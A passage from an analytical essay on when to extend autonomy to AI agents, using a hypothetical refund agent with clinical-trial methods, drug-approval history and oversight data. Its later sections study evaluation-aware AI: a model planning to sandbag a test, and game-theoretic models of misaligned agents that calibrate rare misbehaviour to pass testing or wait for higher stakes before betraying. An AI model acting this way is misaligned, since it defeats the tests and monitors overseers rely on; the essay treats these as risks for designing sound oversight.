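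The policy of Besbes and colleagues shows how much testing this can involve. With two options, a variation budget of 1 and 365,000 tasks, it would restart about every 5,700 tasks, which is just under six days' work. After each restart it treats both options alike, and it always gives each at least about 0.6% of the tasks, or six refunds a day.

*Indexability of Restless Bandit Problems and Optimality of Whittle's Index* (Liu and Zhao, 2008) models a radio user who chooses which channels to try, while each channel switches between good and bad by itself. The belief that an untried channel is good moves towards the share of time that it is good in the long run. Suppose a provider repairs a degraded refund agent after 30 days on average, and a good one degrades after 60. The belief that a switched-off agent is good then rises from zero to 52% after 30 days, but never exceeds 67%. Even that limit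 is below the 74% break-even point, so waiting cannot replace a test as grounds for restoring autonomy.

How often a company should retest an agent it has switched off depends on the cost of a test and the chance of a repair. If a test that reveals the agent's state costs $500, and the company loses $700 for each day a repaired agent stays off, the best interval is about six days. If repairs come only once a year, it is about 23 days. An agent that keeps working under review needs no separate tests, because the reviewer already sees its errors.

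The company can also retest a demoted agent without restoring its permissions, by having it process copies of past refunds, whereas the gambler can learn about a slot machine only by risking money on it.

### Why low regret doesn't protect against catastrophe

Regret measures expected reward added up over many tasks, so a guarantee about it places almost no limit on errors that are very rare and very costly. If one agent causes a $10 million loss once in 10 million tasks and an otherwise identical agent does so once in a million, the second costs $9 more per task on average. To apply the formula of Besbes and colleagues, the company has to rescale its rewards so that $10 million corresponds to 1. With the same budget and number of tasks as before, the guarantee then permits an average shortfall on the order of $176,000 per task, about 20,000 times the $9 the company would lose by always choosing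 the worse agent.

The record would also not help the policy choose. The worse agent has a 69% chance of completing all 365,000 tasks without such a loss, and if the loss does occur, the evidence comes only after the damage is done.

Some newer methods deal with part of the problem. Wei and Srivastava also give versions of their policies for rewards with extreme values, though the guarantees still concern expected regret. In *Restless Bandits with Individual Penalty Constraints*, Zamir and Hou (2026) set a separate limit on the harm from each arm, so that a good total can't hide one dangerous agent. They prove their index policy meets every limit and approaches the best possible reward as the number of arms grows. But each limit applies to expected harm over the long run, so a limit of $10 per task would permit each task to carry a one-in-a-million chance of losing $10 million.

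Policies that keep exploring can add to the danger, because they deliberately give some real tasks to options that look worse. It is reasonable to risk six refunds a day to find out whether a refund agent has recovered, but an agent that once deleted a production database should be retested on a copy.

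## What clinical trials teach about staged exposure

Medical researchers give a new drug to a few people, then to more, while they are still learning whether it is safe, and they stop if it does harm. Their methods suit a company that knows less about its agent than the two-state model assumes, and decades of use have shown where those methods fail.

### Repeated looks at the results

Suppose two treatments are equally good, and researchers test for a difference at the 5% level. A single test has a 5% chance of a false positive, a finding that the treatments differ when they don't. If the researchers test again whenever more results come in, and stop at the first significant one, that chance rises. With five tests it is 14%. It would be 23% if the tests were independent, but each test includes the data from the earlier ones.

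Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, tabulated this inflation and the stricter level that corrects it.

| Number of looks | Overall risk if each look uses the 5% level | Level per look that keeps the overall risk at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 8% | 2.94% |
| 5 | 14% | 1.58% |
| 10 | 19% | 1.06% |
| 20 | 25% | 0.75% |

With unlimited looks at the data, a false positive is certain. Pocock also reported a survey of 40 cancer trials. Investigators in 33 had looked at results while the trial was running, but 22 of the 38 who answered a question about stopping rules had none. Website owners who compare two versions of a page can make the same mistake. In simulations reported in *Approaches to analyzing binary data for large-scale A/B testing*, uncorrected peeking raised the false-positive rate above 8% with two looks and 11% with four.

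The refund company would make this mistake if it let an agent qualify by passing any one of its three fixed-length tests, which allow zero, one and two errors respectively. An agent exactly at the break-even rate has a 5% chance of passing each test but a 9% chance of passing at least one.

### Dividing the risk between looks

Wald's sequential test solves the problem by allowing a decision after every observation, but the committees that monitor trials meet only a few times a year. A group-sequential design sets a limit for each meeting and keeps the overall risk of a false positive at 5%. *Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials* compares the three best-known sets of limits. The table shows how low the p-value must be to stop a trial at each of five evenly spaced looks.

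| Look | Pocock | Haybittle–Peto | O'Brien–Fleming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.016 | 0.001 | 0.000005 |
| 2 | 0.016 | 0.001 | 0.0013 |
| 3 | 0.016 | 0.001 | 0.008 |
| 4 | 0.016 | 0.001 | 0.023 |
| 5 | 0.016 | 0.05 | 0.041 |

Pocock's rule requires the same difference, in standard errors, at every look. O'Brien and Fleming's rule lowers the required difference in inverse proportion to the square root of the information collected, from 4.56 standard errors at the first look to 2.04 at the last. An early result must be overwhelming to stop the trial, but a trial that runs to the end needs only a slightly larger difference than it would have needed without early looks. In the website simulations, one early look of this kind raised the maximum sample from 500 per group to between 502 and 519.

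Pocock's example compared two drug combinations for lymphoma. At the fifth analysis, tumours had shrunk in 31 of 59 patients on one combination and 23 of 67 on the other, which gave a p-value of about 0.04. This was above Pocock's limit, and he called the result interesting but inconclusive. It would have just met the O'Brien–Fleming limit, so researchers have to choose their rule before they see the data.

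Both designs also require researchers to fix the number of looks. In 1983 Gordon Lan and David DeMets removed that requirement with a method called alpha spending. Researchers choose a curve that shows how much of the 5% risk of a false positive they may use by the time they have a given share of the planned information. If the curve is a straight line, a first look at 30% of the information may use 1.5%, and a second at 50% may use another 1%. Researchers set the limit at each look so that it adds exactly that much risk. A curve that stays near zero at first gives limits like those of O'Brien and Fleming.

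The refund company can use this idea to accept either a short clean record or a longer one with an error or two. If it splits its 5% risk equally among three looks, it should grant autonomy after 12,300 refunds with no errors, 16,500 with at most one, or 20,200 with at most two. A good agent passes 70% of the time, about as often as in the single test of 18,900 refunds that allows two errors. Good agents that pass need 15,600 refunds on average, which saves the company about $2,300.

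### Stopping for harm

Many trials require weaker evidence to stop for harm than to stop for benefit. *Aspirin to target arterial events in chronic kidney disease (ATTACK)* gives its monitoring committee this principle and justifies it by "the primacy of patient safety". There are also practical reasons. A trial that stops early for benefit needs strong evidence to persuade doctors elsewhere to change what they do. Stopping for harm only returns the trial's own patients to the care they would otherwise have had, and proving the harm beyond doubt would require more patients to suffer it.

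The size of the difference varies, and some trials have none. In *Statistical analysis plan for the Alveolar Recruitment for Acute Respiratory Distress Syndrome*, a trial of ways to ventilate damaged lungs, the committee reviewed the data after 172 and 344 deaths and needed a p-value below 0.01 for higher mortality. In *DOuble SEquential External Defibrillation for Refractory Ventricular Fibrillation (DOSE VF)*, a trial for patients whose hearts had not responded to ordinary shocks, the limit for harm was a one-sided 0.0005. That limit may have been justified because standard care was already failing these patients, so a false alarm would have denied them the chance of a better treatment.

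Other trials rely on judgement to decide when to stop. According to *When enough is enough*, the committee for FEAST, a trial of fluids for severely ill African children, had no numerical rule and needed "proof beyond reasonable doubt". In *Stopping guidelines for an effectiveness trial*, Tyson, Pedroza and colleagues (2016) complain that guidelines are often vague or missing, and advise investigators to decide in advance how to weigh benefits against hazards.

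For the refund company, the equivalent of stopping a trial for harm is revoking the agent's autonomy. Weaker evidence is enough to do this if the fallback is as safe as standard care usually is, but not if the fallback is the error-prone temporary staff.

### Dose escalation

Raising an agent's autonomy most closely resembles the first trials of a cancer drug in people. At that stage, researchers are looking for the highest dose that patients can tolerate, and they approach it in steps. The traditional procedure is the 3+3 rule:

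1. Give a dose to three patients and watch them for a fixed period, often about a month.
2. If none of them has a serious side effect, move up to the next dose.
3. If one does, give the same dose to three more patients, and move up only if none of those has one.
4. If two or more patients at a dose have one, stop and choose the dose below.

A dose that seriously harms 10% of patients passes this test 91% of the time. The pass rate falls to 49% for a dose that harms 30% and to 17% for one that harms half. If three patients have no side effects, the zero-failure bound still allows a side-effect rate of up to 63%. Such small groups are useful because doctors accept serious side effects in perhaps a quarter of patients with advanced cancer.

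The refund company can keep the rule but replace each group of three patients with 3,000 refunds. A dose that harms one patient in three causes an average of one serious side effect in a group of three, and an agent at the break-even rate makes an average of one harmful error in 3,000 refunds.

Suppose the agent already handles simple returns alone, and the company wants to add claims for damaged goods. The company lets the agent pay 3,000 of these claims unattended and traces every payment immediately. If it finds no error, the agent keeps the new permission. If it finds one, the agent must complete another 3,000 claims without an error. After a second error, the company withdraws the permission. A good agent keeps the permission 91% of the time and a degraded one 6%. When an agent loses it, the two harmful errors have cost the company $6,000.

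The 3+3 rule uses only the results from the current dose. In 1990 John O'Quigley, Margaret Pepe and Lloyd Fisher proposed the continual reassessment method, which uses the results from every dose tried. Researchers first guess how toxic each dose is, then link the guesses in a model, so that a side effect at one dose raises the estimates for all of them. After each patient or small group, they update the model by Bayes' rule and choose the dose whose estimated toxicity is closest to a target. In practice, they usually start with a low dose and don't skip untested doses.

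For the refund agent, kinds of claim can take the place of doses. Suppose the agent's error rate is either what the company hopes on every kind of claim or ten times that on every kind. The company adds a kind of claim when the agent's expected error rate on it is at most 1 in 3,000.

| Kind of claim | Error rate if as good as hoped | Error rate if ten times worse | Belief needed that it is as good as hoped |
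|---|---|---|---|
| Simple returns | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 37% |
| Damaged goods | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 74% |
| Disputed claims | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 500 | 93% |

The agent may start with simple returns when the belief is 50%. After it handles about 2,330 of them without an error, the belief reaches 74% and the company adds damaged-goods claims. Another 1,640 of those claims without an error raise the belief to 93%, which is enough to add disputed claims. One harmful error at that point lowers the belief to 56%, and the company limits the agent to simple returns again.

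This method is faster than the 3+3 rule only because it assumes that errors on all three kinds of claim rise and fall together. That assumption may be wrong, since an agent could be excellent at simple returns but very bad at disputes. A cautious company would use the model to decide when to try the next kind of claim, then use a fresh group of traced payments to decide whether to continue.

Some side effects, such as damage from radiotherapy, can appear months after treatment, so a trial that waited for every patient's full result before each step would take years. In 2000 Ying Kuen Cheung and Rick Chappell published a time-to-event version of the continual reassessment method, known as TITE-CRM. In its simplest form, a patient who has completed a third of the observation period without a side effect counts as roughly a third of a patient.

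Harmful refunds may also come to light late. If they do so evenly over 30 days, a refund that the agent paid ten days ago with no reported error counts as a third of a fully observed one. At 1,000 refunds a day, 13 days without a reported error count as about 3,000 fully observed refunds. Issuing 3,000 refunds and observing each for the full 30 days would take 33 days.

The faster method risks more harm. A degraded agent would have made 13 harmful errors in those 13 days, and only about three would have come to light. If the company sent the agent a tenth of the traffic, collecting the same amount of evidence would take 45 days, but a degraded agent would make only four or five harmful errors. The weights also depend on when errors surface. If customers complain only when their monthly statement arrives, two weeks without complaints may provide no evidence that the agent is reliable.

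### When patients or care change during the trial

Response-adaptive randomisation gives more patients the treatment that has done better so far, much as a bandit algorithm does. It can mislead researchers if conditions change during the trial, and the same would happen at a refund desk. Suppose the agent and the staff each handle half the refunds in January, and both make minor errors on 2% of them. In February the claims are easier, both make errors on 1%, and the agent handles 90% of the work. If the number of refunds is the same each month, the agent's error rate over the two months is 1.4% and the staff's is 1.8%, although neither was better in either month.

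Villar, Bowden and Wason (2017), in *Response‐adaptive designs for binary responses*, simulated trials of equally good treatments whose success rates all rose over time. A rise of eight percentage points or more substantially increased false positives under two rules that aim to give as many patients as possible the better treatment. These were Thompson sampling, which assigns patients according to the probability that each treatment is best, and a rule based on the Gittins index. The false positive rate barely changed under a rule designed for statistical power, or under a version of the Gittins rule for three or more groups that keeps at least an equal share of patients in the control group, which receives standard care.

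A changing mix of patients has the same effect. In one simulation with three treatment groups, the share of patients with a favourable biological marker rose from 50% to 95%. The unprotected Gittins rule then had a false positive rate of about 17% instead of 5%. An analysis that took the marker into account reduced this to about 6%. Researchers can make this adjustment only if they know what has changed and record it.

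A randomisation test doesn't require that knowledge. It repeats the allocation rule many times on the observed outcomes to see how often chance alone would produce a difference as large as the one observed. In the two-treatment trials of Villar and colleagues, the test kept false positives at about 5% even under a strong trend. But it detected a real improvement from 30% to 70% in only 61% of 150-patient trials, compared with 81% for the ordinary test when there was no trend. Trials with equal randomisation detected it 99% of the time. However, the adaptive rule gave 87% of patients the better treatment, compared with half under equal randomisation.

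Robertson, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Response-adaptive randomization in clinical trials*, find that published views of the method are hard to reconcile. Designers of newer trials try to limit the method's problems. For example, *Optimizing a Bayesian hierarchical adaptive platform trial design for stroke patients* averages the adaptive shares of patients assigned to each treatment with an equal split, and estimates the drift in response rates as part of the analysis. In simulations, the model recovered steady trends accurately.

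A related dispute is about which controls to use in platform trials, where treatments enter and leave over several years and share one control group. Researchers can compare a treatment added late with concurrent controls, who joined while it was in the trial, or with the whole control group. Using the whole group gives more precise results with fewer new patients on the standard treatment. In 2021, however, Lori Dodd, Boris Freidlin and Edward Korn warned that the earlier patients may not be comparable. Supporters reply that a model can estimate how outcomes changed over time from treatments whose periods in the trial overlap. Benjamin Saville and colleagues published one such model, the "Bayesian time machine", in 2022. The correction works only if time has affected all the treatments alike, and researchers cannot fully check that for a treatment that wasn't in the trial earlier.

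The refund company relies on non-concurrent controls whenever it compares this month's agent with last year's staff. It can avoid this by giving a random tenth of refunds to the staff for as long as the agent works alone. If the agent's minor errors double, the staff's error rate can help show whether the agent got worse or the claims got harder. With a normal error rate of 1%, the staff would make about seven minor errors on their 700 refunds a week if the claims were unchanged, and about 14 if the claims had become twice as hard. Harmful errors are too rare for this comparison. Villar and colleagues reserved at least a third of patients for the control group in their three-group trials, so their results don't show that a tenth is always enough.

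International rules for adaptive trials are still in draft. ICH, the council that harmonises drug regulators' requirements, endorsed its draft guideline *Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025), known as E20, for public consultation on 25 June 2025. Some respondents asked for explicit recognition of platform trials, according to *Overview of comments received on ICH E20 Guideline on adaptive designs* from EMA, the European regulator. The expert group will consider the comments before it settles the final text. Eglovitch's *ICH adopts GCP Annex 2, announces progress on other guidelines* (2026) does not list E20 among the guidelines that ICH adopted or advanced at its June 2026 assembly.

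### How much risk of a false positive to accept

The 5% level is a convention that ignores how much harm each kind of mistake does. In drug approval, it usually means that a drug that doesn't work has a 2.5% chance of being approved. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, calculated the chance that would minimise total harm for different diseases. It was between 23.9% and 27.8% for pancreatic cancer, about ten times the standard, and between 1.2% and 1.5% for prostate cancer, where the standard is too lenient by this measure.

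The earlier version of the calculation, in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (Montazerhodjat and Lo, 2015), finds the sample size and limit with the lowest expected total harm to patients. Harm is measured on a scale where death counts as 1. Each patient who takes an ineffective drug suffers a harm of 0.07, a figure drawn from American data on the adverse effects of medical treatment. Each patient who misses an effective drug suffers a harm equal to the severity of the disease, which combines deaths and disability and is 0.71 for pancreatic cancer and 0.05 for prostate cancer. The model also includes the harm that patients suffer during the trial, and it assumes a 50% chance, before the trial, that the drug works.

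The resulting decision has the same form as the refund company's break-even belief of 74%. After the trial, the regulator should approve the drug if the probability that it works is above

harm of an ineffective drug ÷ (harm of an ineffective drug + harm of missing an effective one)

This comes to about 9% for pancreatic cancer and 58% for prostate cancer.

The model probably overstates the case for leniency in severe diseases, because it treats the whole burden of the disease as the harm from rejecting an effective drug. The drugs in the model have small effects and would relieve only part of that burden. The general conclusion, which doesn't depend on the exact figures, is that an organisation that uses one standard of evidence for all its agents will be too strict where the fallback is poor and too lenient where it is good.

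### Provisional approval and slow withdrawal

The FDA, the American drug regulator, can approve a drug for a serious condition early, based on an indirect measure such as tumour shrinkage. The manufacturer must then run a further trial to confirm that patients benefit. This programme, called accelerated approval, resembles granting an AI agent autonomy on incomplete evidence, and it has a long record of withdrawn approvals.

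In February 2011 the FDA approved Makena, an injection to prevent premature birth. A trial of 463 women had found fewer births before 37 weeks, but it was not designed to measure whether the babies were healthier. *FDA withdraws pre-term birth drug Makena* (Craven, 2023) reports that the results of the confirmatory trial came in 2019, three years late. Among its 1,708 women, 11.0% of those on Makena gave birth before 35 weeks, compared with 11.5% on placebo, and serious problems among the babies were about equally common in both groups.

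Withdrawal took several more years. An advisory committee voted 9–7 for withdrawal in 2019, and the FDA's drug centre proposed it on 5 October 2020. The manufacturer asked for a hearing nine days later. Witten (2023), in *Presiding Officer’s Written Report Summarizing Public Hearing and Providing Recommendations*, recounts that the agency granted the request in August 2021 and held the hearing in October 2022, after a year of disputes over documents and procedure. The committee then voted 15–0 that the trial had not confirmed a benefit. The manufacturer could sell the drug until the FDA ended the approval in April 2023, twelve years after granting it and two and a half years after proposing to withdraw it.

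Makena's withdrawal was slow even by the standards of the programme. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* covers 166 approved uses of cancer drugs from 1992 to 2022. The median time was 3.1 years from early to full approval and 3.8 years from early approval to withdrawal, but a quarter of the withdrawals took more than 7.9 years. Approvals from the programme's first two decades took longer to withdraw. *Analysis of FDA's Accelerated Approval Program Performance December 1992–December 2021* gives a median time to withdrawal of 10.4 years for approvals from the first decade and 9.7 years for those from the second.

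After a negative trial, doctors prescribe a drug less even before the regulator acts, but they don't stop entirely. *Exposure to US Cancer Drugs With Lack of Confirmed Benefit* examined treatment for five cancers. Early-approved drugs that the FDA or their makers later withdrew were used in 35.5% of new courses of treatment before the negative trials were published, and in 15.7% between publication and withdrawal.

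According to *US Food and Drug Administration Accelerated Approval Program for Nononcology Drug Indications*, the programme also brought drugs for conditions other than cancer to patients about four and a half years sooner, and three-quarters of those approvals later became permanent. Early approval looks reasonable on these figures, but withdrawing it was slow when the confirming evidence arrived late or was negative.

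Congress changed the rules in December 2022. The FDA can now require a confirmatory trial to start before early approval, manufacturers must report progress every six months, and the withdrawal procedure is shorter. Experts interviewed by Craven disagree about the effect. Joseph Ross of Yale expects fewer delays. Daniel Aaron, a physician and lawyer, thinks the withdrawal procedure is still long and that the agency could again approve a drug on weak evidence.

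An organisation can write better terms for its own agents by making each permission expire unless confirming evidence arrives by a set date. If approval instead continues until someone proves the case against it, whoever wants to keep the agent running gains from delay. The rule for appeals also matters, because letting a degraded refund agent keep working during a 30-day appeal would cost the company $60,000, while suspending a good one would cost $21,000. The agent should therefore keep working during an appeal only if the company still puts the probability that it is good above 74%.

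### A drug stays the same

Drug trials rely on the treatment staying the same. Tablets made years apart contain the same molecule, so an old result still applies to a new batch. Even so, Makena's two trials produced conflicting results, and the manufacturer and the FDA argued over whether differences between the women in each trial explained the conflict. When an agent's new record contradicts its old one, the company also has to ask whether the agent itself has changed.

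An agent's errors also tend to cluster, whereas one patient's side effect doesn't cause another's. So 3,000 refunds may provide much less evidence than 3,000 patients.

The platform trial is the best design for a changing agent. Each new version enters as a new treatment, starts at a low autonomy level and advances based on its own record, while the refunds randomly assigned to staff serve as the control group for all versions. If an update arrives every three weeks and each version must pass three steps of at least three days each, it spends at least nine of its 21 days on those steps. If the company can keep one version in use for three months, the same steps take only about a tenth of the time.

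## When behaviour under review does not predict behaviour without it

Cancer researchers learn about a higher dose by giving it to patients, but a company that reviews every refund its agent handles learns only how the agent behaves under review. The company then uses that record to decide whether to stop reviewing. The statistical methods assume that evidence from one autonomy level applies at the next. That assumption can fail because the record is poor, because unreviewed work differs from reviewed work, or because the agent behaves differently when it expects that no one will check its work.

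### What an approval proves

By default, Claude Code asks its user before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of these requests, and warns that people who click "approve" all day stop paying close attention. The 93% doesn't prove inattention, since most of the requests may be harmless. But the log doesn't show whether a user approved a request after careful thought or by reflex.

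Approving proposals without examining them lowers q, the share of harmful errors that are discovered. If the refund company's reviewers examine half of the proposals and approve the rest unread, and nobody finds the errors they miss, q is one half. Nine thousand approved refunds then support an upper limit of 1 in 1,500 on the agent's error rate instead of 1 in 3,000, and the nine-day test has to run for 18 days.

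Reviewer attention that declines over time is more dangerous, because it makes the agent seem to improve. Suppose a degraded agent makes one harmful error per 1,000 refunds, and reviewers catch 90% of these errors in the first month but only 30% in the third. The recorded error rate falls from about 1 in 1,100 to 1 in 3,300, so the agent appears to have dropped below the break-even rate of 1 in 3,000 even though its actual error rate is the same.

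Attention did decline in a flight simulator study, *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993). Forty people steered and managed fuel by hand while software monitored the instruments for malfunctions, and they had to catch whatever the software missed. The software's reliability stayed constant for some people and switched between low and high every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, the people whose software had constant reliability were detecting substantially fewer of its failures than the others were.

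*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) reports one such experiment with 24 people. The software caught 14 of every 16 malfunctions at its high setting and 9 of 16 at its low one. People whose software alternated between the two settings came to detect more than 80% of its failures. Detection stayed low among people whose software kept to one setting, and it made no significant difference which setting that was. Later research, summarised in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, has found complacency in experts as well as novices and suggests that it is more likely with highly reliable systems. A good refund agent is far more reliable than the simulator's software, since its reviewer would see a harmful error only about once in ten days.

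When the people in the simulator only had to watch the instruments, they detected failures very efficiently, even with constant reliability. The refund company could therefore stop its reviewers from answering emails while they review. It could also plant wrong refunds among the proposals, much as AWS inserts artificial cases with known answers. This breaks the monotony and measures q directly. If reviewers catch 12 of 20 planted errors, q is about 60%. Their general impression of the agent is a poor substitute for this measurement. In *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, an experiment with automation whose reliability changed, people's trust depended on its initial reliability and did not adjust to the later changes.

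*Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026) argues that approvals cannot show whether an agent's choice rests on the reasons in its record. It proposes testing this on occasional samples. A reader who took no part in the work sees only the record and predicts whether a specific change to the task would change the agent's choice. The agent then handles both the original and the altered task afresh. If the recorded reason for a refund is the purchase date, changing that date to one outside the return window should reverse the decision, but changing the customer's name should not. The paper leaves open how much the share of correct predictions would differ from the approval rate in practice.

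### How experienced users supervise an agent

Experienced users of a coding agent are more likely to stop approving each action. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions (a turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops). Anthropic interprets this as experienced users replacing approval with monitoring.

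The figures fit that explanation but do not prove it. The data on automatic approval cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions when the study appeared in February had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have differed from others from the start. Anthropic adds that experienced users may set harder tasks, and that newcomers may not have changed the default setting. Interruptions are also an imprecise measure of error. Users supplied missing context or corrections in 32% of them, but in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to continue alone. None of these figures measures how many errors users missed.

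Anthropic also claims a "deployment overhang", meaning that models can handle more autonomy than they exercise in practice. The longest 0.1% of turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, rising steadily rather than jumping with each new model. Among Anthropic's staff, the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a person nearly five hours.

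This is reasonable evidence that agents could do more work alone, but much weaker evidence that they could do it with few enough harmful errors. Supervisors may be intervening less because the agents work better or because they themselves are paying less attention, and a 50% success rate is little help in judging whether an agent can keep harmful errors below 1 in 3,000. Anthropic itself points out that METR's figure measures task difficulty, not how long the agent runs, and is not directly comparable with the length of a turn. If there is an overhang at the refund desk, it costs the company $700 a day, but the company can detect it only from a record of harmful errors.

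Anthropic advises against rules that require a person to approve every action, because they would add friction without necessarily making agents safer. In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model approves or blocks actions instead. It blocked 0.4% of 10,000 actions from ordinary use, and let through 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. The cases also came from sessions where a person had refused or later flagged the action, so the sample excludes overreach that nobody noticed.

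In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the second model identified the danger but wrongly treated something earlier in the session, such as approval of a similar action, as consent. The refund company makes much the same inference when it treats thousands of approvals under review as a reason to end review.

### Conditions that review removes

In shadow running, an agent processes copies of live tasks while staff make the real decisions, and the company compares the two. This is cheap and harms no customers, but it uses the staff's decisions as the standard, and staff make mistakes too. Suppose staff wrongly pay one refund in 2,000 and a good agent wrongly pays one in 10,000. Staff will then be at fault in five out of six disagreements over a wrongful payment, so the company has to check who was right about each disputed refund before it blames the agent.

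Shadow running also misses how other people respond to the agent's autonomy. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) considers agents whose greater reach changes the problems they face. It finds that the decision to delegate then depends on expected value, which can favour a capable agent with somewhat wrong goals over a perfectly aligned one with little reach. At a refund desk, fraudsters may change the problem. Suppose one claim in 100 is fraudulent and the agent wrongly pays one in 100 of those, or one harmful error per 10,000 refunds. If fraudsters learn that no person looks at the claims, and fraudulent claims rise to 5%, the same agent makes one harmful error per 2,000 and autonomy loses 50 cents a refund. The shadow record could not have shown this, because fraudsters had no reason to change their behaviour while staff still made the decisions.

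Review can also prevent an agent from building on its own mistakes. In the earlier example of clustered errors, each harmful error added 1 in 200 to the error rate, and this extra risk fell by 1% with each refund. Each error therefore causes half of another on average, which doubles the total once the errors caused by later errors are included. If a reviewer's correction prevents these further errors, an agent that makes one error per 5,000 refunds under review will make one per 2,500 without it, which is worse than break-even.

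A reviewed record may contain too few of the tasks that matter most. In a sample of nearly a million actions by agents built on its models, Anthropic estimated that a person was involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones. Both figures are upper limits, because the method sometimes counted human involvement where there was none. Approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows. Only 0.8% of the actions appeared to be irreversible. A record of 9,000 actions would then include about 72 irreversible ones, and even if none of the 72 contained an error, we could conclude only that the error rate for such actions is probably below 1 in 24.

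### Agents that can recognise a test

All these problems can arise with an agent that behaves the same whether or not anyone is checking, but some systems behave differently when they are tested. Volkswagen's diesel cars had software that recognised an emissions test and switched to a cleaner mode until it was over. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) uses this case to show that a system can defeat a test without desires or understanding. Deception can also arise without anyone programming it. In one experiment with simulated evolution, researchers removed digital organisms that replicated too quickly during test episodes, and the organisms evolved to replicate slowly in tests and quickly the rest of the time.

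Language models can recognise tests too. In an early example that Kovařík and colleagues reproduce, Claude 3.7 had read that a high score in biology would prevent its deployment. In its written reasoning, the model first planned to give some wrong answers, then concluded that this looked like a test of ethical behaviour, and it submitted the correct ones. *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents* (2026) notes that frontier models may recognise an evaluation and change their behaviour, so its test environments imitate real use, and language models checked them for signs of a test. An agent that recognises a test may still behave the same way outside it, but the company can no longer assume this.

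A refund agent may not need any skill to recognise that its actions are under review, since the payment system may return the message "awaiting approval".

Kovařík and colleagues use an example to show how much the value of testing depends on whether an agent can recognise the tests. A company gives a coding agent 1,000 tests and, if it never misbehaves in them, uses it 10,000 times. The company starts with even odds that the agent is misaligned, meaning that it prefers to write insecure code once in use. If a misaligned agent misbehaved on a fixed 1% of tasks, passing all 1,000 tests would reduce the odds of misalignment to less than 1 in 20,000. But a misaligned agent that can recognise the tests complies in all of them and misbehaves afterwards, so the odds stay even however many tests the company runs.

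The result is different if the agent cannot distinguish tests from real use and doesn't remember earlier tasks. It then has to choose a single probability p of misbehaving on any task. Its expected gain is proportional to

(1 − p)^1,000 × p

The first factor is the chance of passing every test, and the second is the share of later tasks on which the agent misbehaves. The agent does best with p = 1/1,001, which gives it a 37% chance of passing. If it passes, it writes about ten pieces of insecure code. A clean result raises the company's belief that the agent is aligned from 50% to only 73%. With ten times as many tests, a misaligned agent would misbehave more rarely and be about as likely to pass, but the expected harm after passing would fall from ten pieces of insecure code to one.

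An agent may have only partial clues about whether it is being tested. If real use often contains a sign that never appears in tests, a misaligned agent can behave well until it sees that sign, and extra tests achieve nothing. If tests often contain a sign that never appears in real use, the absence of that sign suggests real use, so the agent misbehaves in the more realistic tests that lack it, where the company can catch it. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) likewise notes that testing in simulation depends on the agent being unable to tell the simulation from the real world.

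Kovařík and colleagues call their models basic illustrations. They warn that extra tests would not reduce harm in this way if the agent could cause damage that the evaluator doesn't recognise.

### When small stakes reveal a bad agent

Economists have studied how fast to trust a partner who may be dishonest. *Starting small and renegotiation* (Watson, 1999) models two partners who are unsure of each other, set the stakes together, and can each betray the other at any time. The stakes start small and rise as the partners learn about each other. *Starting Small and Commitment* (Watson, 2002) shows that good partners can cooperate this way however pessimistic they are at the start.

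*Starting small in project choice* (Hua and Watson, 2022) adapts the model to a principal and an agent, which is closer to the refund company's position. In each period, the principal chooses stakes α between 0 and 1. If the agent cooperates, both earn α and the relationship continues. If the agent betrays, it gains αx, the principal loses in proportion to α, and the relationship ends. Only the agent knows x, the value of betrayal measured in periods of cooperation. Each period of delay multiplies the value of a payoff by δ. An agent with x below 1/(1 − δ) is good, because it gains more from permanent cooperation at constant stakes than from betrayal. An agent with a higher x is bad and will betray eventually.

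A bad agent betrays now instead of in the next period if that pays more than one period of cooperation followed by betrayal at the new stakes. This is the case when

next stakes ÷ current stakes < (x − 1)/(δx)

The table applies the condition to an example from Hua and Watson in which δ is about 0.905 and agents with x above about 10.5 are bad. The last column shows the number of steps needed to raise the limit on unattended refunds from $17 to $3,000 at that rate of growth.

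| Value of betrayal, x | Growth in stakes per period above which the agent waits | Steps from $17 to $3,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 11.5 | 0.9% | about 570 |
| 20 | 5.0% | about 110 |
| 30 | 6.8% | about 80 |
| Extremely high | 10.5% | about 50 |

Small stakes therefore expose a bad agent only if they grow too slowly to make waiting worthwhile for it. The earlier refund ladder goes from $17 to $100 and then to $3,000. With stakes rising sixfold and then thirtyfold, every bad agent in this example would pass the first two stages and betray at the third. Stakes must grow more slowly to expose more patient agents. If δ is 0.99, growth of just over 1% a period is enough to make every bad agent wait.

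The agent also has to believe that the company will keep to its schedule. If all bad agents betrayed in the first period, the company would know in the second that the remaining agent was good, and would want to raise the stakes to the maximum immediately. A bad agent that foresees this does better to wait and betray when the stakes are highest. Hua and Watson therefore look for schedules that the company would never want to speed up or delay. In these schedules, the stakes still start small and rise gradually to the maximum, and cooperation is possible whatever the mix of good and bad agents. If a company often skips stages under commercial pressure, a strategic agent has a reason to behave well until the company skips one.

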